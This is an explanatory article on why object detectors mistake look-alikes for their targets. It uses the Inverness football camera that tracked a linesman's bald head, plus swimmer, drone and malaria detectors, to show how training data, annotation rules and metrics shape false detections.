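# Object detectors that mistake other things for their target, and what the mistakes show about specification

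## What an object detector does and what counts as a false detection

An object detector is a computer model trained on example images to draw boxes around objects in new images. It gives each box the name of a kind of object and a confidence score from 0 to 1. Developers build a detector to find a target class, such as pedestrians, drones, swimmers, weapons, malaria parasites or footballs. Anything else in the scene is a non-target object. A false detection is a box labeled as the target where there is no target. Some false detections fall on bare ground or image noise. Others fall on a look-alike, a real thing that shares visible features with the target. These tend to recur because the look-alike is usually still there in the next frame.

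A well-documented case comes from a football match in Scotland between Inverness Caledonian Thistle and Ayr United on 24 October 2020. Covid rules kept supporters out of the Inverness ground, so the league had arranged pay-per-view coverage, filmed by an unmanned Pixellot camera. The club had promised "AI, ball-tracking technology" in an announcement that the Indian broadcaster NDTV reproduced. The Inverness Courier's *Inverness Caley Thistle fans puzzled after unmanned camera followed linesman's head* reports that the camera kept turning from the ball to the bald head of a linesman, John McCrossan, who was working in autumn sunshine. Mogg's *A.I. fail as robot TV camera follows bald head* describes a fan's compilation of the clips, in which the view seems to settle on the play and then swings back to the linesman.

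Accounts differ on how much viewers missed. The Inverness Courier says that they missed some of the action, including the build-up to Ayr's goal. The technology site TNW says that they missed the goal itself, and cites a tweet by an Ayr supporter. *AI mistakes referee’s bald head for football* (2020), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, repeats TNW's claim because it is a copy of TNW's story. One angry viewer claimed to have seen the ball for only half the match, while the league spoke of "a few brief instances of wandering cameras". Neither said exactly how long the ball was out of view. The commentator apologised on air.

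Pixellot said it was "aware of the issue with linesman" and already working on an improvement for the next game (STV News, *Camera confuses linesman’s bald head for ball during match*, 2020). It later told The Verge that the head looked like the ball, that the camera angle made the head appear to be inside the pitch, and that the yellow ball used that day added to the confusion (summarised in Forziati, *AI’s Confusion Over a Bald Head*, 2020). Pixellot also said it had fixed the error shortly after the game, but Forziati's summary does not describe the fix.

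### From image to action

Martin's *Pixellot Scores a Goal for Amateur Sports by Automating Video Analysis* describes systems with up to four fixed cameras, whose pictures the software can stitch into a panorama of the whole field. Convolutional neural networks, which pass small learned filters across an image, then follow the game. NVIDIA's *Kicking Games Up a Notch* adds that the platform creates an "automatic viewframe" that simulates a camera operator. The swing towards the touchline that viewers saw was therefore probably this frame moving across a wider picture, rather than a camera turning.

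Martin does not go into the design of the networks, but a football detector from the same period shows what such a system has to do. Komorowski, Kurzejamski and Sarwas (2019) built DeepBall to find the ball in long-shot video, so that clubs and academies could analyse their players.

The detector takes a single frame of video and produces candidates, which are places where a target might be. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe two main approaches in *Ultralytics YOLO26*. Two-stage detectors propose a set of regions, then classify and adjust each one. One-stage detectors predict boxes and classes densely across the whole image in a single pass, which is much faster. DeepBall is a one-stage detector simplified for a small target. Instead of predicting boxes, it divides the frame into a grid, with one cell for each four-by-four block of pixels. The published configuration has 268 rows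 and 480 columns, so the detector could report a ball at nearly 129,000 places.

Each candidate then receives a score for each class. DeepBall has one target class, and gives every cell a probability of "ball" and a probability of "background", which add up to one. A detector for twenty kinds of object would give each candidate twenty scores, and label the box with the highest-scoring class. Either way, the classes are fixed before the detector processes the scene. DeepBall has no output for "head", so it can only classify a head correctly as background or wrongly as a ball.

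Several neighbouring candidates usually fit the same object, so the next step removes duplicates. The standard method, non-maximum suppression, keeps the candidate with the highest score, deletes others that overlap it heavily, then repeats this with those that remain. Jocher and colleagues note that most convolutional detectors still work this way, although some newer ones, including their own, learn to give one box per object and skip this step. Neither approach helps against a look-alike; suppression, for example, deletes the second and third boxes on the linesman's head but leaves the first.

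Each remaining candidate must score above the alert threshold before the system reports a detection or acts on it. Komorowski and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on a set of annotated images reserved for this purpose. Because a game has one ball, their system in match mode returns only the highest-scoring place in the frame, and only if its score is above the threshold. Under such a rule, a bald head that scores above the threshold can be reported as the ball if it outscores the visible ball or if a player's body hides the ball. Pixellot's remark about the yellow ball makes sense if its software used a similar rule. The ball's colour could not make McCrossan's head look more like a ball, but it could lower the real ball's score, which the head had to beat.

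The last step is to act on the detector's output, a box and a score. DeepBall passes positions to a tracking program, Pixellot's software moves the viewframe, and other systems sound an alarm or send a picture to a guard. How much harm a false detection does depends almost entirely on what the owner has connected to the detector.

To train a detector, people first have to supply the right answers. DeepBall's came from a public set of videos of Italian Serie A matches. Annotators labeled 20,000 frames by hand; about 7,000 show the ball, and in the rest it is absent or players hide it. For this detector, everything else in those frames, from heads and socks to advertising boards, counts as background. During training the network produces its scores for a frame, and a formula called the loss measures, as a single number, how far the scores are from the annotators' labels. An algorithm then adjusts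 the filters slightly to reduce that number. After many passes through the frames, the filters mostly give high scores at the marked places and low scores elsewhere, although no one has given the network a definition of a ball.

### Precision and recall

An evaluator tests a detector by comparing its boxes with annotators' boxes on images that the detector did not train on. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020) describe the normal rule in *TIDE*, a toolbox for sorting detection errors. A box is correct if it names the right class and its overlap with an annotated object exceeds a set value, commonly 0.5. Each annotated object can match only one box. A matched box is a true positive, an unmatched box is a false positive, or false detection, and an unmatched annotated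 object is a false negative, or missed target.

Two ratios follow. Precision is the share of reported detections that are right, and recall is the share of real targets that the detector found:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

*Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection* (Adeniji, Obasi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a detector trained to find malaria parasites in photographs of stained blood. The researchers ran it on 412 images in which experts had marked 2,374 parasites. It returned 4,059 boxes, of which 2,080 were right and 1,979 wrong, and it missed 294 parasites. Precision was therefore 51 per cent (2,080 of 4,059) and recall 88 per cent (2,080 of 2,374). These figures count every box with a score of 0.10 or more, a low threshold that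 the researchers chose to collect as many errors as possible. Elsewhere they report 68 per cent precision and 73 per cent recall for the same model, as one would expect from a stricter threshold, which produces fewer false boxes but misses more parasites.

Neither ratio uses true negatives, the places where the detector rightly reported nothing. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) notes that evaluators report these less often in object detection. This makes sense because an image has no natural number of places without a ball. If one counted DeepBall's cells, a frame in which the detector mistook the linesman's head for the ball would still contain well over 128,000 correct decisions, and the system would look almost perfect even though it showed viewers the wrong thing.

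### What the wrong box contains

A box can be wrong because it fits the object badly or duplicates another box. Apart from these errors, there are three kinds of false detection.

The box in a false detection may contain no object at all, only background such as a patch of grass or sensor noise. It may contain a non-target object, meaning a real object that belongs to none of the detector's classes. Or it may contain an object from one of the detector's classes labeled as another, as when a detector with classes for cows and horses reports a cow as a horse.

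McCrossan's head was a non-target object, and so was the snack bag that set off a gun alert at a school. Mistaking a non-target object for a target can look much like confusing two known classes. *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2021) shows a picture of sheep given to a detector that had classes for cows and horses but none for sheep. The detector reported cows and a horse, with confidence between 90 and 98 per cent. When a detector calls a cow a horse, it has the correct class available but scores it too low. This detector had no correct class for the sheep, so it should have reported nothing.

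Designers of ball detectors have known about this kind of mistake for years. In February 2019, twenty months before the match in Inverness, Komorowski and colleagues listed players' heads among the things that resemble a ball. *FootAndBall* (2019) reports that its detector sometimes mistook white socks or clutter beyond the edge of the pitch for the ball. *BlurBall* (2025) claims the best ball detection in table tennis but still names white shoes, hands and logos on shirts as a common source of false positives.

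Standard accounts of error do not distinguish a box on an unannotated object from a box on nothing. Bolya and colleagues sort errors into six types, one of which, "background error", covers every box with little or no overlap with any annotated object. A set of ball images has no annotations for heads, so a box on a head and a box on empty grass both count as background errors.

The malaria study shows how much this can hide. Adeniji and colleagues used the toolbox and found that 95 per cent of their false boxes were background errors, which they define as boxes where no real object exists. Yet they blame debris from the stain, fragments of burst cells and possibly young parasites that the experts had failed to mark. Debris and fragments are real objects, and a detection of an unmarked parasite would be correct. Their tests measured how far the false boxes lay from white blood cells, the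 cause they had set out to check. The results are strong evidence against that cause, but they do not identify what was in the boxes.

Researchers who try to separate the errors define them differently. Miller and colleagues distinguish kinds of non-target object that appear unlabelled in the training images, which the detector is trained to ignore, from kinds that never appear there. They call a false detection an open-set error only if the object belongs to a never-seen kind. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) studies detectors that take their class names as text, and counts any box that overlaps no labelled object as an open-set error. On that wider definition, seven such detectors made between 1.8 and 11.7 times as many open-set errors as mix-ups between known classes. However, two of the detectors have exactly the same total of open-set errors, 1,485,600,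 and another two share a total of 495,200, which suggests that the count included a fixed number of boxes per image, however low their scores. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to how often a look-alike would score above an alert threshold.

A detector may ignore an unfamiliar object instead of producing a false detection, as Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindMeIfYouCan*. The owner of a ball camera wants it to ignore a head in this way. The paper also finds that a detector more readily mistakes an object for a known class when the object is close to that class in kind and appearance.

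### What the designers wanted and what they built

In 2018, Ortega, Maini and colleagues at DeepMind set out terms for the gap between what a designer wants and what an AI system does. Alexander (2018), in *AI and safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, remarked that this problem is older than machine learning and not limited to software. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, define three levels. The *ideal specification* is a hypothetical description of the task that fully matches the designer's wishes. For the ball camera, it would be something like showing the people at home the play, which for most of a match means keeping the ball in the picture. The *design specification* is what the designers actually put into the system to represent those wishes. In a detector, that means the training images, the labels and the loss, and outsiders know Pixellot's only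 in outline. The *revealed specification* is what the system's behaviour in use shows it to be doing. At Inverness, the camera was following something small, round and shiny, which was sometimes the ball and sometimes John McCrossan's head. The ideal and revealed specifications plainly differed that afternoon, but we cannot tell from the match reports whether this was a specification failure, because the fault may have been in the design specification or in how the trained network handled a new scene.

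## What training asks of the detector and what it leaves unsaid

Of everything that makes up a detector's design specification, only the loss fits on one line. A standard version is:

loss = sum of class costs over all candidates + λ × sum of box costs over candidates on an annotated object

To calculate the classification loss, the training program compares each candidate with the annotators' boxes. The right answer is the object's class if the candidate lies on an annotated object, and "background" otherwise. The loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. It is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, and 2.30 for 0.1, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than a hesitant one.

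The box loss measures how badly the predicted box fits the annotator's box. A simple version is one minus the intersection over union, so a perfect fit gives zero. The designers choose λ, which sets how much the box's fit counts relative to the correct label.

*Unsupervised Human Detection with an Embedded Vision System* (Lygouras, Santavas and colleagues, 2019) describes the loss of the YOLO family in three parts, one for the class, one for the box, and one for the network's confidence that the box holds an object. Even with this extra confidence part, the right answers still come from the annotators' boxes.

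As with DeepBall, only the annotators' boxes define the target, and everything else in the pictures is background. Training can therefore teach a network to ignore only objects that appear in its training images.

### A swimmer detector meets a buoy

Suppose a rescue service wants a drone that finds swimmers. From a distance, a buoy and a swimmer's head are both small rounded things sticking out of the water. *Enhancing Robustness of Human Detection Algorithms in Maritime SAR* (2024) aims to distinguish people from boats, kayaks and buoys. In a hypothetical example, a detector partway through training gives a buoy a 0.8 probability of being a swimmer. The penalty for that prediction depends on the training images.

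If no training image contains a buoy, no term in the loss depends on how the detector scores one. The algorithm adjusts the filters to fit the swimmers and water in the training images, and the score for a buoy is a by-product. That score may be low if the filters respond to arms and shoulders, or high if they respond to anything round that stands out from the water, and the loss can be the same in both cases.

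If buoys appear in the images but nobody boxed them, the correct label for each is "background". The detector gave that label a probability of only 0.2 for this buoy, so the loss is 1.61, and the next adjustment lowers the buoy's swimmer score. The loss is lower when the network treats buoys like waves and foam. The effect on other buoys depends on which ones were in the training images. Training on many pictures of red buoys may not determine the score for a white one.

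If buoys have their own class, classifying one as "background" is also an error. A detector that assigns a buoy probabilities of 0.8 for swimmer, 0.1 for buoy and 0.1 for background has a classification loss of 2.30, plus a box loss if the box fits badly. Training now favours cues that separate buoys from both people and water. The owner can discard the predicted buoy boxes when the detector is in use. But someone has to draw boxes around the buoys in the training images, and then perhaps around the driftwood, the seals and the floating rubbish.

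The buoy example is invented, but Lygouras and colleagues had the same problem with boats. They were building a drone to find swimmers and drop a life ring to them. No suitable dataset existed, so they gathered pictures of swimmers from the internet and filmed more from the air. After the first round of training they saw "a significant number of false positive detections, such as boats". They then collected about as many new images containing the objects the network had mistaken for swimmers. The final set had 9,000 images, half of them negative, meaning they contained no swimmer.

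The researchers say the new images raised recall and mean average precision, and report final figures of 70 and 67 per cent. However, false detections lower precision rather than recall, and the paper gives neither a precision figure nor the earlier scores, so we cannot tell how many boats the final detector still mistook for swimmers. This matters because the drone flies towards the centre of the box, descends and releases the ring.

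Rocks caused a similar problem in *MOBDrone* (Cafarelli, Ciampi and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 126,170 video frames filmed off a beach near Pisa. The researchers tested nine detectors that had learned "person" from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, without further training on the sea footage. The best reached an average precision of only 0.378 for people, and they note that rocks and other background objects often triggered false detections. COCO may well contain rocks, but probably few filmed by a drone from 60 metres above the sea, so this case is close to that of the buoy that never appears in training.

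### What public datasets do with look-alikes

The treatment of buoys has changed in SeaDronesSee, a public collection of drone footage for sea rescue. The first version, described in *SeaDronesSee* (Varga, Kiefer and colleagues, 2021), had no class for buoys. Its six classes were swimmer, floater (a swimmer in a life jacket), life jacket, boat, person on a boat with a life jacket, and person on a boat without one. The researchers deliberately left driftwood, birds and the coast without boxes so that detectors would learn to tell them from the targets.

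The second version has 14,227 images and a buoy class. *1st Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2023* (Kiefer, Kristan and colleagues, 2022) lists its classes as swimmer, boat, jetski, buoy and life-saving appliance, which means a life vest or belt. In the workshop's competition on this version, the winning detector had an average precision of 0.80 for boats, 0.69 for buoys, 0.50 for life-saving appliances and 0.44 for swimmers. These scores are averaged over strict requirements for overlap, and about half of the errors made by the two best entries were badly fitting boxes. The scores do not show how often a detector reported a buoy as a swimmer. The competition also did not compare the same detector trained with and without the buoy class, so its results do not show what the class achieved.

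A detector does not always learn to recognize a look-alike, even when the look-alike has its own class. In Varga and colleagues' tests on the first version, the best detector scored 78.1 out of 100 for swimmers and 82.4 for floaters, but 0.6 for unworn life jackets. There were few examples of these jackets, and from far away they are easy to confuse with people on boats.

The 2022 competition also had a second track, in which the organisers merged all the classes into one, "non-water". Because the labels differ, a box on a buoy is a correct detection in that track, while the same box labelled "swimmer" is an error on the main track.

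Since 2017, teams in the Drone-vs-Bird challenge have competed to find small drones in video, often with birds in the same sky. The organisers box the drones but not the birds, although birds are the main disturbance, as *SynDroneVision* (2024) points out. A bird therefore counts as background, like the unboxed buoy. *Sequence Models for Drone vs Bird Classification* (2022) reported that the best-performing method of 2021 failed to tell distant birds from drones in most scenarios. That method examined one frame at a time, but at such distances the wingbeat, which shows only across several frames, is crucial for telling the two apart.

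Laroca, dos Santos and Menotti (2025), who finished in the top three that year, trained their detector on birds as a separate class and discarded its bird boxes at the end. *Improving Small Drone Detection Through Multi-Scale Processing and Data Augmentation* describes how they supplemented the organisers' 77 videos with images from other collections, two of which had boxes for birds. A version trained on drones alone did "slightly worse", but they give no figures. The comparison is also hard to interpret because the birds in the organisers' videos had no labels. A bird could therefore count as a bird in one image and as background in another, although "drone" was a wrong answer in both.

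Laroca and colleagues report a mean average precision of 0.74 over seven validation videos, with scores for individual videos ranging from 0.45 to 0.99. The average is probably somewhat too high, because they moved videos between the training and validation sets partly according to how the model performed on them. In one of the harder videos, a drone crosses a hillside where distant rocks and plants looked so much like small drones that the researchers sometimes confused the two, too.

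Some newer collections label the birds. *EGD-YOLO* (2025) describes the data for another competition, the IEEE's VIP Cup, whose colour images have boxes around about 36,000 drones and 30,000 birds. *SimD3* (2026), a set of computer-generated images, has boxes around birds in only some parts, so users can treat birds as a class or as clutter.

For look-alikes, the content of the negative images matters more than their number. About 28 per cent of the MOBDrone images show only clear water. A detector can learn from these not to report waves, but it can learn nothing about buoys or driftwood because none appear in them. Other images in the collection have boxes for boats, surfboards, pieces of wood and life buoys. *Event-Based Person Detection for Maritime UAV Search* (2026) keeps all of these classes, and 392 of its 843 test samples have no annotated person, so they can be used to check for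 false detections.

### The annotators' rules

Annotators need instructions on what to box, because the loss does not define what counts as a target. For a car's pedestrian detector, the instructions settle whether to box a person on a poster, a statue, a mannequin in a shop window, or a reflection in the glass. None of these will step into the road, so the car's designers presumably want the detector to ignore them, but it can only learn this if the annotators leave them unboxed. If the annotators box mannequins, reporting a mannequin as a pedestrian meets the design specification, even if it doesn't meet the ideal one.

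If the instructions say nothing, annotators may disagree. Suppose they box three in ten of the mannequins, and the network can find no difference between those and the rest. If p is the probability of "pedestrian" that it gives them all, its average class cost is:

average cost = −0.3 ln p − 0.7 ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest when p is 0.3, so the network's best score for a mannequin is the share of mannequins that the annotators happened to box. The same applies to swimmers and buoys so distant that they look identical. If three in ten of those specks are swimmers, the loss is lowest when every speck scores 0.3.

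The sea datasets differ even in how they label real people. The person class in MOBDrone includes people in the water and people on boats or boards. The first version of SeaDronesSee labeled these groups separately, so that a detector could tell someone in the water from someone safely on deck. A detector that reports a sailor on a boat as a person is right under MOBDrone's rule, but a rescue service looking for someone overboard might well call that report a false alarm.

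Annotators also need a rule for objects they cannot identify. According to *Deep Learning-Based Object Detection in Maritime Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Imagery* (2023), the TinyPerson dataset has a separate label for an "uncertain sea person" and marks some regions to be ignored. The second version of SeaDronesSee blacks out such regions, so the ambiguous objects never reach the network.

LandingAI's *Surfer Counter*, a software company's tutorial on counting surfers with a beach camera, has a simpler rule: "if you cannot tell if it's a surfer just don't label it". The stated purpose is to avoid confusing the model. Under a standard loss, however, an unlabeled speck counts as background, so the loss penalizes the network for reporting a surfer there even if the speck was one.

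### Targets that the annotators missed

Training also penalizes a network for correctly finding a target that an annotator overlooked, just as it does for reporting an unboxed buoy. Kiefer and colleagues rechecked their images by hand and found 404 missing boxes in the training set, 81 in the validation set and 193 in the test set. Most were in still images, where the annotators had no video to help them. A few hundred missing boxes may do little harm among thousands of good ones. But annotators probably overlook small, faint swimmers most often, and those are the people a rescue service most needs help to find.

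Missing boxes distort test scores as well. When Kiefer and colleagues rescored the competition entries on corrected labels, the winner's average precision at an overlap of 0.5 rose from 0.91 to 0.95, because some of its supposed errors were annotation mistakes. Montoya and colleagues found a similar fault in a benchmark for unknown objects, which counts every detection as wrong because its images should contain none of the detector's classes. Some of the images did show people, and others showed dining tables on which annotators had marked the spoons, glasses and food but not the table, so a detector lost marks for correctly reporting the table.

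If a labeled box has slipped off the drone onto empty sky, training rewards the network for detecting a drone there and penalizes it for detecting the real one. Laroca and colleagues found large errors in two of the Drone-vs-Bird videos, which they attributed to labels out of sync with the frames. They corrected the labels and published them.

### Networks that fit the same data equally well

Even perfect labels would not determine which network training produces. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on test data from the same source as the training data but behave differently on other data. In one experiment, they trained fifty copies of an image classifier on the same photographs, changing only the random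 seed, which determines random choices such as the order of the training images. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on photographs with heavy pixelation or altered contrast.

Later work was more reassuring about ordinary test scores. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) compared many models and found that accuracy on familiar data often closely predicts accuracy on shifted data, with some exceptions. A better score is therefore usually a good sign, but it is not enough to predict how a model will treat a particular kind of unfamiliar object. Both works deal mainly with whole-image classifiers rather than detectors.

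Detectors with the same overall score can perform differently even on objects included in the test. In the SeaDronesSee competition, two entries built on the same family of detectors both scored 0.52 overall, but one scored 0.39 for life-saving appliances and 0.59 for buoys, while the other scored 0.25 and 0.63. Their makers had trained them differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of random seeds. We can see these differences only because the organisers labelled those objects and published a score for each class.

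Neither training nor testing measures how a detector responds to an object that is absent from both sets of images. If a rescue service trained its swimmer detector twice on footage without buoys, it could get two networks that find swimmers equally well, only one of which mistakes buoys for swimmers. Testing them on more footage without buoys would not show which one makes that mistake.

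## Which visual cues lead to the mistake

If a swimmer detector that never trained on buoys gives a buoy a high score, the buoy probably shares some visual cue with the swimmers in the training images. That cue may have picked out swimmers correctly in every training image, even if it is a poor guide to what a swimmer is. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls a decision rule a shortcut if it does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. Such a rule depends on a shortcut cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not define the target.

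Their simplest example is a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, a star sat at the top right or bottom left, and a moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it did no better than guessing once the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned their positions. A rule based on shape would have fitted the training pictures just as well, and so would one that counted white pixels, because the moons were smaller than the stars. A convolutional network would have avoided this shortcut, since it applies the same filters at every position, but it can learn others.

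Image classifiers, which label a whole picture without drawing boxes, have recognised cows on grass but failed to recognise cows on a beach. Another network learned to spot a metal token in one hospital's X-rays. By combining the token with that hospital's pneumonia rate, the network could predict pneumonia fairly well despite having learned little about the disease.

Both cues do help predict the label, since cows usually stand on grass and patients at a hospital with more pneumonia are more likely to have it. If developers set aside a random part of the same images for testing, the cues work there too, and a model that relies on them scores well. Adding photographs from the same sources mostly adds more cows on grass. The usual classification loss adds to the problem because once one simple cue predicts the labels, the loss is already low, and further training does little to teach the model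 other cues. For a swimmer detector, such a cue could be "small, round and sticking out of the water".

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks also use predictive features that people cannot see at all. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they distinguish:

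useful feature: the average of y · f(x) is above zero

robust feature: the average is still above zero after an adversary has made the most harmful small change to each image

A feature can be useful without being robust, and ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and fragile features. To show that fragile features carry real information, researchers used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered the pixels of each photograph very slightly, until an ordinary classifier put it in a different class, and then relabelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", although a person would still see a dog. A new network trained only on these pictures classified 63.3 per cent of ordinary, correctly labelled photographs correctly. Guessing would get 10 per cent right, and normal training gave 95.3 per cent. In a harder version, every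 picture of one class received the same wrong label, so that the visible features pointed consistently to the wrong answer, and the network still got 43.7 per cent right.

The experiment is good evidence that networks learn to use whatever predicts the label. It is less direct evidence about look-alikes, because anyone can see the features that a buoy and a head share. Also, not every error comes from a regularity in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples have other causes, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one trained network.

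### Natural Adversarial Objects

In *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021), Lau, Kim and colleagues looked for confident mistakes in unaltered photographs. They ran EfficientDet-D7, a leading detector at the time, on OpenImages, a public collection of about 1.9 million photographs with boxes for 600 classes. The detector had been trained on COCO, which has only 80 classes. The researchers kept an image if the detector gave a score above 0.8 to a box that matched no annotated object, or that matched one but had the wrong class. This left 43,860 candidate images.

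Some of these apparent mistakes were bound to be correct detections, because OpenImages has boxes for only some of the objects in each picture. Five annotators checked each candidate and decided by majority vote. They removed images with a wrong label or a badly placed box, and images where the object was blurred, partly hidden, or only a drawing or poster. Other annotators then drew boxes around every object that belonged to a COCO class in the remaining 7,934 images, 9,943 objects in all.

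Most of the published mistakes are easy to understand. The detector reported a shark as an airplane, a coin as a clock, a moth as an umbrella, a skull as a doughnut and a yellow flower as a bunch of bananas. Coins and clocks are both round, often metallic, and have characters near the rim. A shark's fin looks like the tail of a plane. COCO has no class for sharks or coins, but the published mistakes also include confusions between classes it does have, such as a car reported as a motorcycle.

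Lau and colleagues tested seven detectors on the collection. The table gives mean average precision out of 100. For the last column, they ignored false detections on objects outside the 80 COCO classes, which they call out-of-distribution. YOLOv3's COCO score comes from a different COCO test set than the other detectors' scores.

| Detector | COCO | Natural Adversarial Objects | Ignoring out-of-distribution objects |
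|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 21.2 | 13.5 | 22.8 |
| RetinaNet-R50 | 39.2 | 11.1 | 19.5 |
| YOLOv3 | 33.0 | 10.0 | 17.5 |
| Mask R-CNN R50 | 37.9 | 15.2 | 24.6 |
| EfficientDet-D2 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 25.4 |
| EfficientDet-D4 | 49.3 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| EfficientDet-D7 | 53.4 | 13.6 | 26.6 |

EfficientDet-D7 lost about three quarters of its score, and Mask R-CNN three fifths. In the last column, most of the scores rise by two thirds or more, and Faster R-CNN ends up a little above its COCO result, though the researchers describe the improvement as slight. False detections on objects with no correct class therefore account for a good part of the loss, including about a third of EfficientDet-D7's (13 points out of 40).

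The collection exaggerates EfficientDet-D7's drop in score because the researchers included only images on which that model made a confident error. The smaller EfficientDet-D4 scores lower on COCO but higher here, as one would expect if the selection put D7 at a disadvantage. The selection also weakens the researchers' conclusion that newer detectors had become no more robust, since D7 was the most accurate detector in the comparison. The other models' drops are better evidence that detectors share these mistakes. None of the scores measures how common the mistakes are, because the 7,934 images are about 0.4 per cent of those searched.

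Lau and colleagues trace many of the errors to gaps in COCO, whose makers gathered photographs by searching Flickr for the 80 classes. None of the classes was fish, so few of the photographs show underwater scenes. To check this, Lau and colleagues used another network to summarise each image as a list of 2,048 numbers, and compared the three collections. Their difficult images were concentrated in regions where COCO had few images. One cluster contained fish that the detector had labelled as birds, and another contained insects that it had labelled as umbrellas.

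### Texture or parts

Lau and colleagues tested which cues EfficientDet-D7 used by rearranging the image inside each box it had predicted. They swapped two randomly chosen patches, did this three times, and ran the detector again. They repeated the process ten times. On average, the probability of the predicted class changed only modestly, and the detector still labeled a shark with its body rearranged "airplane". They concluded that the detector relied more on local texture and small parts than on overall shape.

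This fitted a well-known result about image classifiers. Geirhos and colleagues had made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Classifiers usually named the texture, while people named the shape. But swapping a few patches can leave a shark's fin whole, so the detector may have been using the fin's outline rather than the skin.

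Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, separated these possibilities for classifiers by removing one kind of cue at a time. ResNet-50, a standard network, kept 80 per cent of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture but kept the edges. It kept 83 per cent when they cut each picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall outline but leaves many parts intact. It kept only 28 per cent with a six-by-six grid, which also breaks up the parts. The network therefore depended mainly on the shapes of parts. If detectors resemble it, the fin explains the shark error better than the skin does.

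After training with a modern recipe, the same network kept 62 per cent with the finer grid. A newer network, ConvNeXtV2, kept 65 per cent, and people kept 76 per cent. The balance also depends on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues found that classifiers for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture, and those for medical images more on colour. The stain debris in the malaria study may also share its colour with the parasites.

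Researchers still disagree about how much networks rely on texture, partly because their tests measure different things. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that a picture with conflicting cues shows which cue a network follows, but not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. The original test pictures also had the misleading texture all over the background. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raised ordinary networks' apparent preference for shape about as much as special training had. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), however, still finds that standard networks mostly follow texture when the cues conflict, and that training with language shifts them towards shape. These tests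 all use networks that classify or encode whole images, so they are only indirect evidence about detectors.

### Background and neighbouring objects

Lau and colleagues also tested whether the surroundings mattered. They used Mask R-CNN, which outlines objects as well as boxing them, to cut out the most confidently detected object in each image and place it on six new backgrounds: underwater, beach, forest, road, mountain and sky. The probability of the predicted class changed little. In a separate test on 1,000 images, they estimated how much each pixel contributed to the score, and for most classes, most of the contribution came from inside the box. When EfficientDet-D4 mistook a ceiling fan for an airplane, the blades contributed most and the indoor setting apparently contributed little. The researchers argue that a detector that used context more might have given an "airplane" under water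 a lower score.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained networks on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras at ten places in the American Southwest, then tested them on the same kinds of animal at nine other places. A whole-image classifier's error rate rose from 19 per cent at the original places to 41 per cent at the new ones. Cropping the pictures to the animals lowered both rates, but errors still more than doubled, from 8 to 20 per cent. Background was therefore probably not the only difficulty, as lighting and camera angle also differed between places. The detectors' mean average precision fell much less, from about 77 to 71.

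A detector has to find the object before naming it, which may explain this advantage. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, found a similar difference on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong. One classifier named 7 per cent of the objects correctly, while a detector built around the same network named 22 per cent correctly. Background may therefore mislead a detector less than it misleads a classifier.

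Adding an object to an image can change how a detector labels the other objects. *The Elephant in the Room* (Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos, 2018) pasted an elephant into different positions in a photograph of a living room. At several positions the detector missed the elephant, and at one it reported a chair. Other objects in the room lost their boxes or changed class. In a wider test on 29 images, pasting in an object substantially changed the detections of the original objects at 20.6 per cent of positions. The figure fell to 4.5 per cent when the researchers counted only positions where the pasted object covered none of the others. Most of the disturbance thus came from covering other objects, but some of it affected objects that the pasted one did not touch. The researchers acknowledge that the cut edges of a pasted object are also unlike anything in a normal photograph.

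They also examined a partly visible cat that a detector had labelled a zebra. Blanking out everything outside the box did not change the label. When they also blanked out the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat, the detector correctly reported a cat. This is a single example, but it shows that pixels inside the box can cause a mistake even when they are not part of the object. A box around something in a person's hand usually includes the hand, and an inspector general found that hand position set off the alert over the snack bag at Kenwood High School.

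A later experiment helps to explain how a detector can ignore its surroundings in one test and depend on them in another. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, moved objects from COCO photographs onto other natural scenes and tested five detectors, including recent ones such as YOLO26, RF-DETR and D-FINE. To measure how well an object suits a scene, they used normalised pointwise mutual information:

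NPMI(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))] / −log p(a, b)

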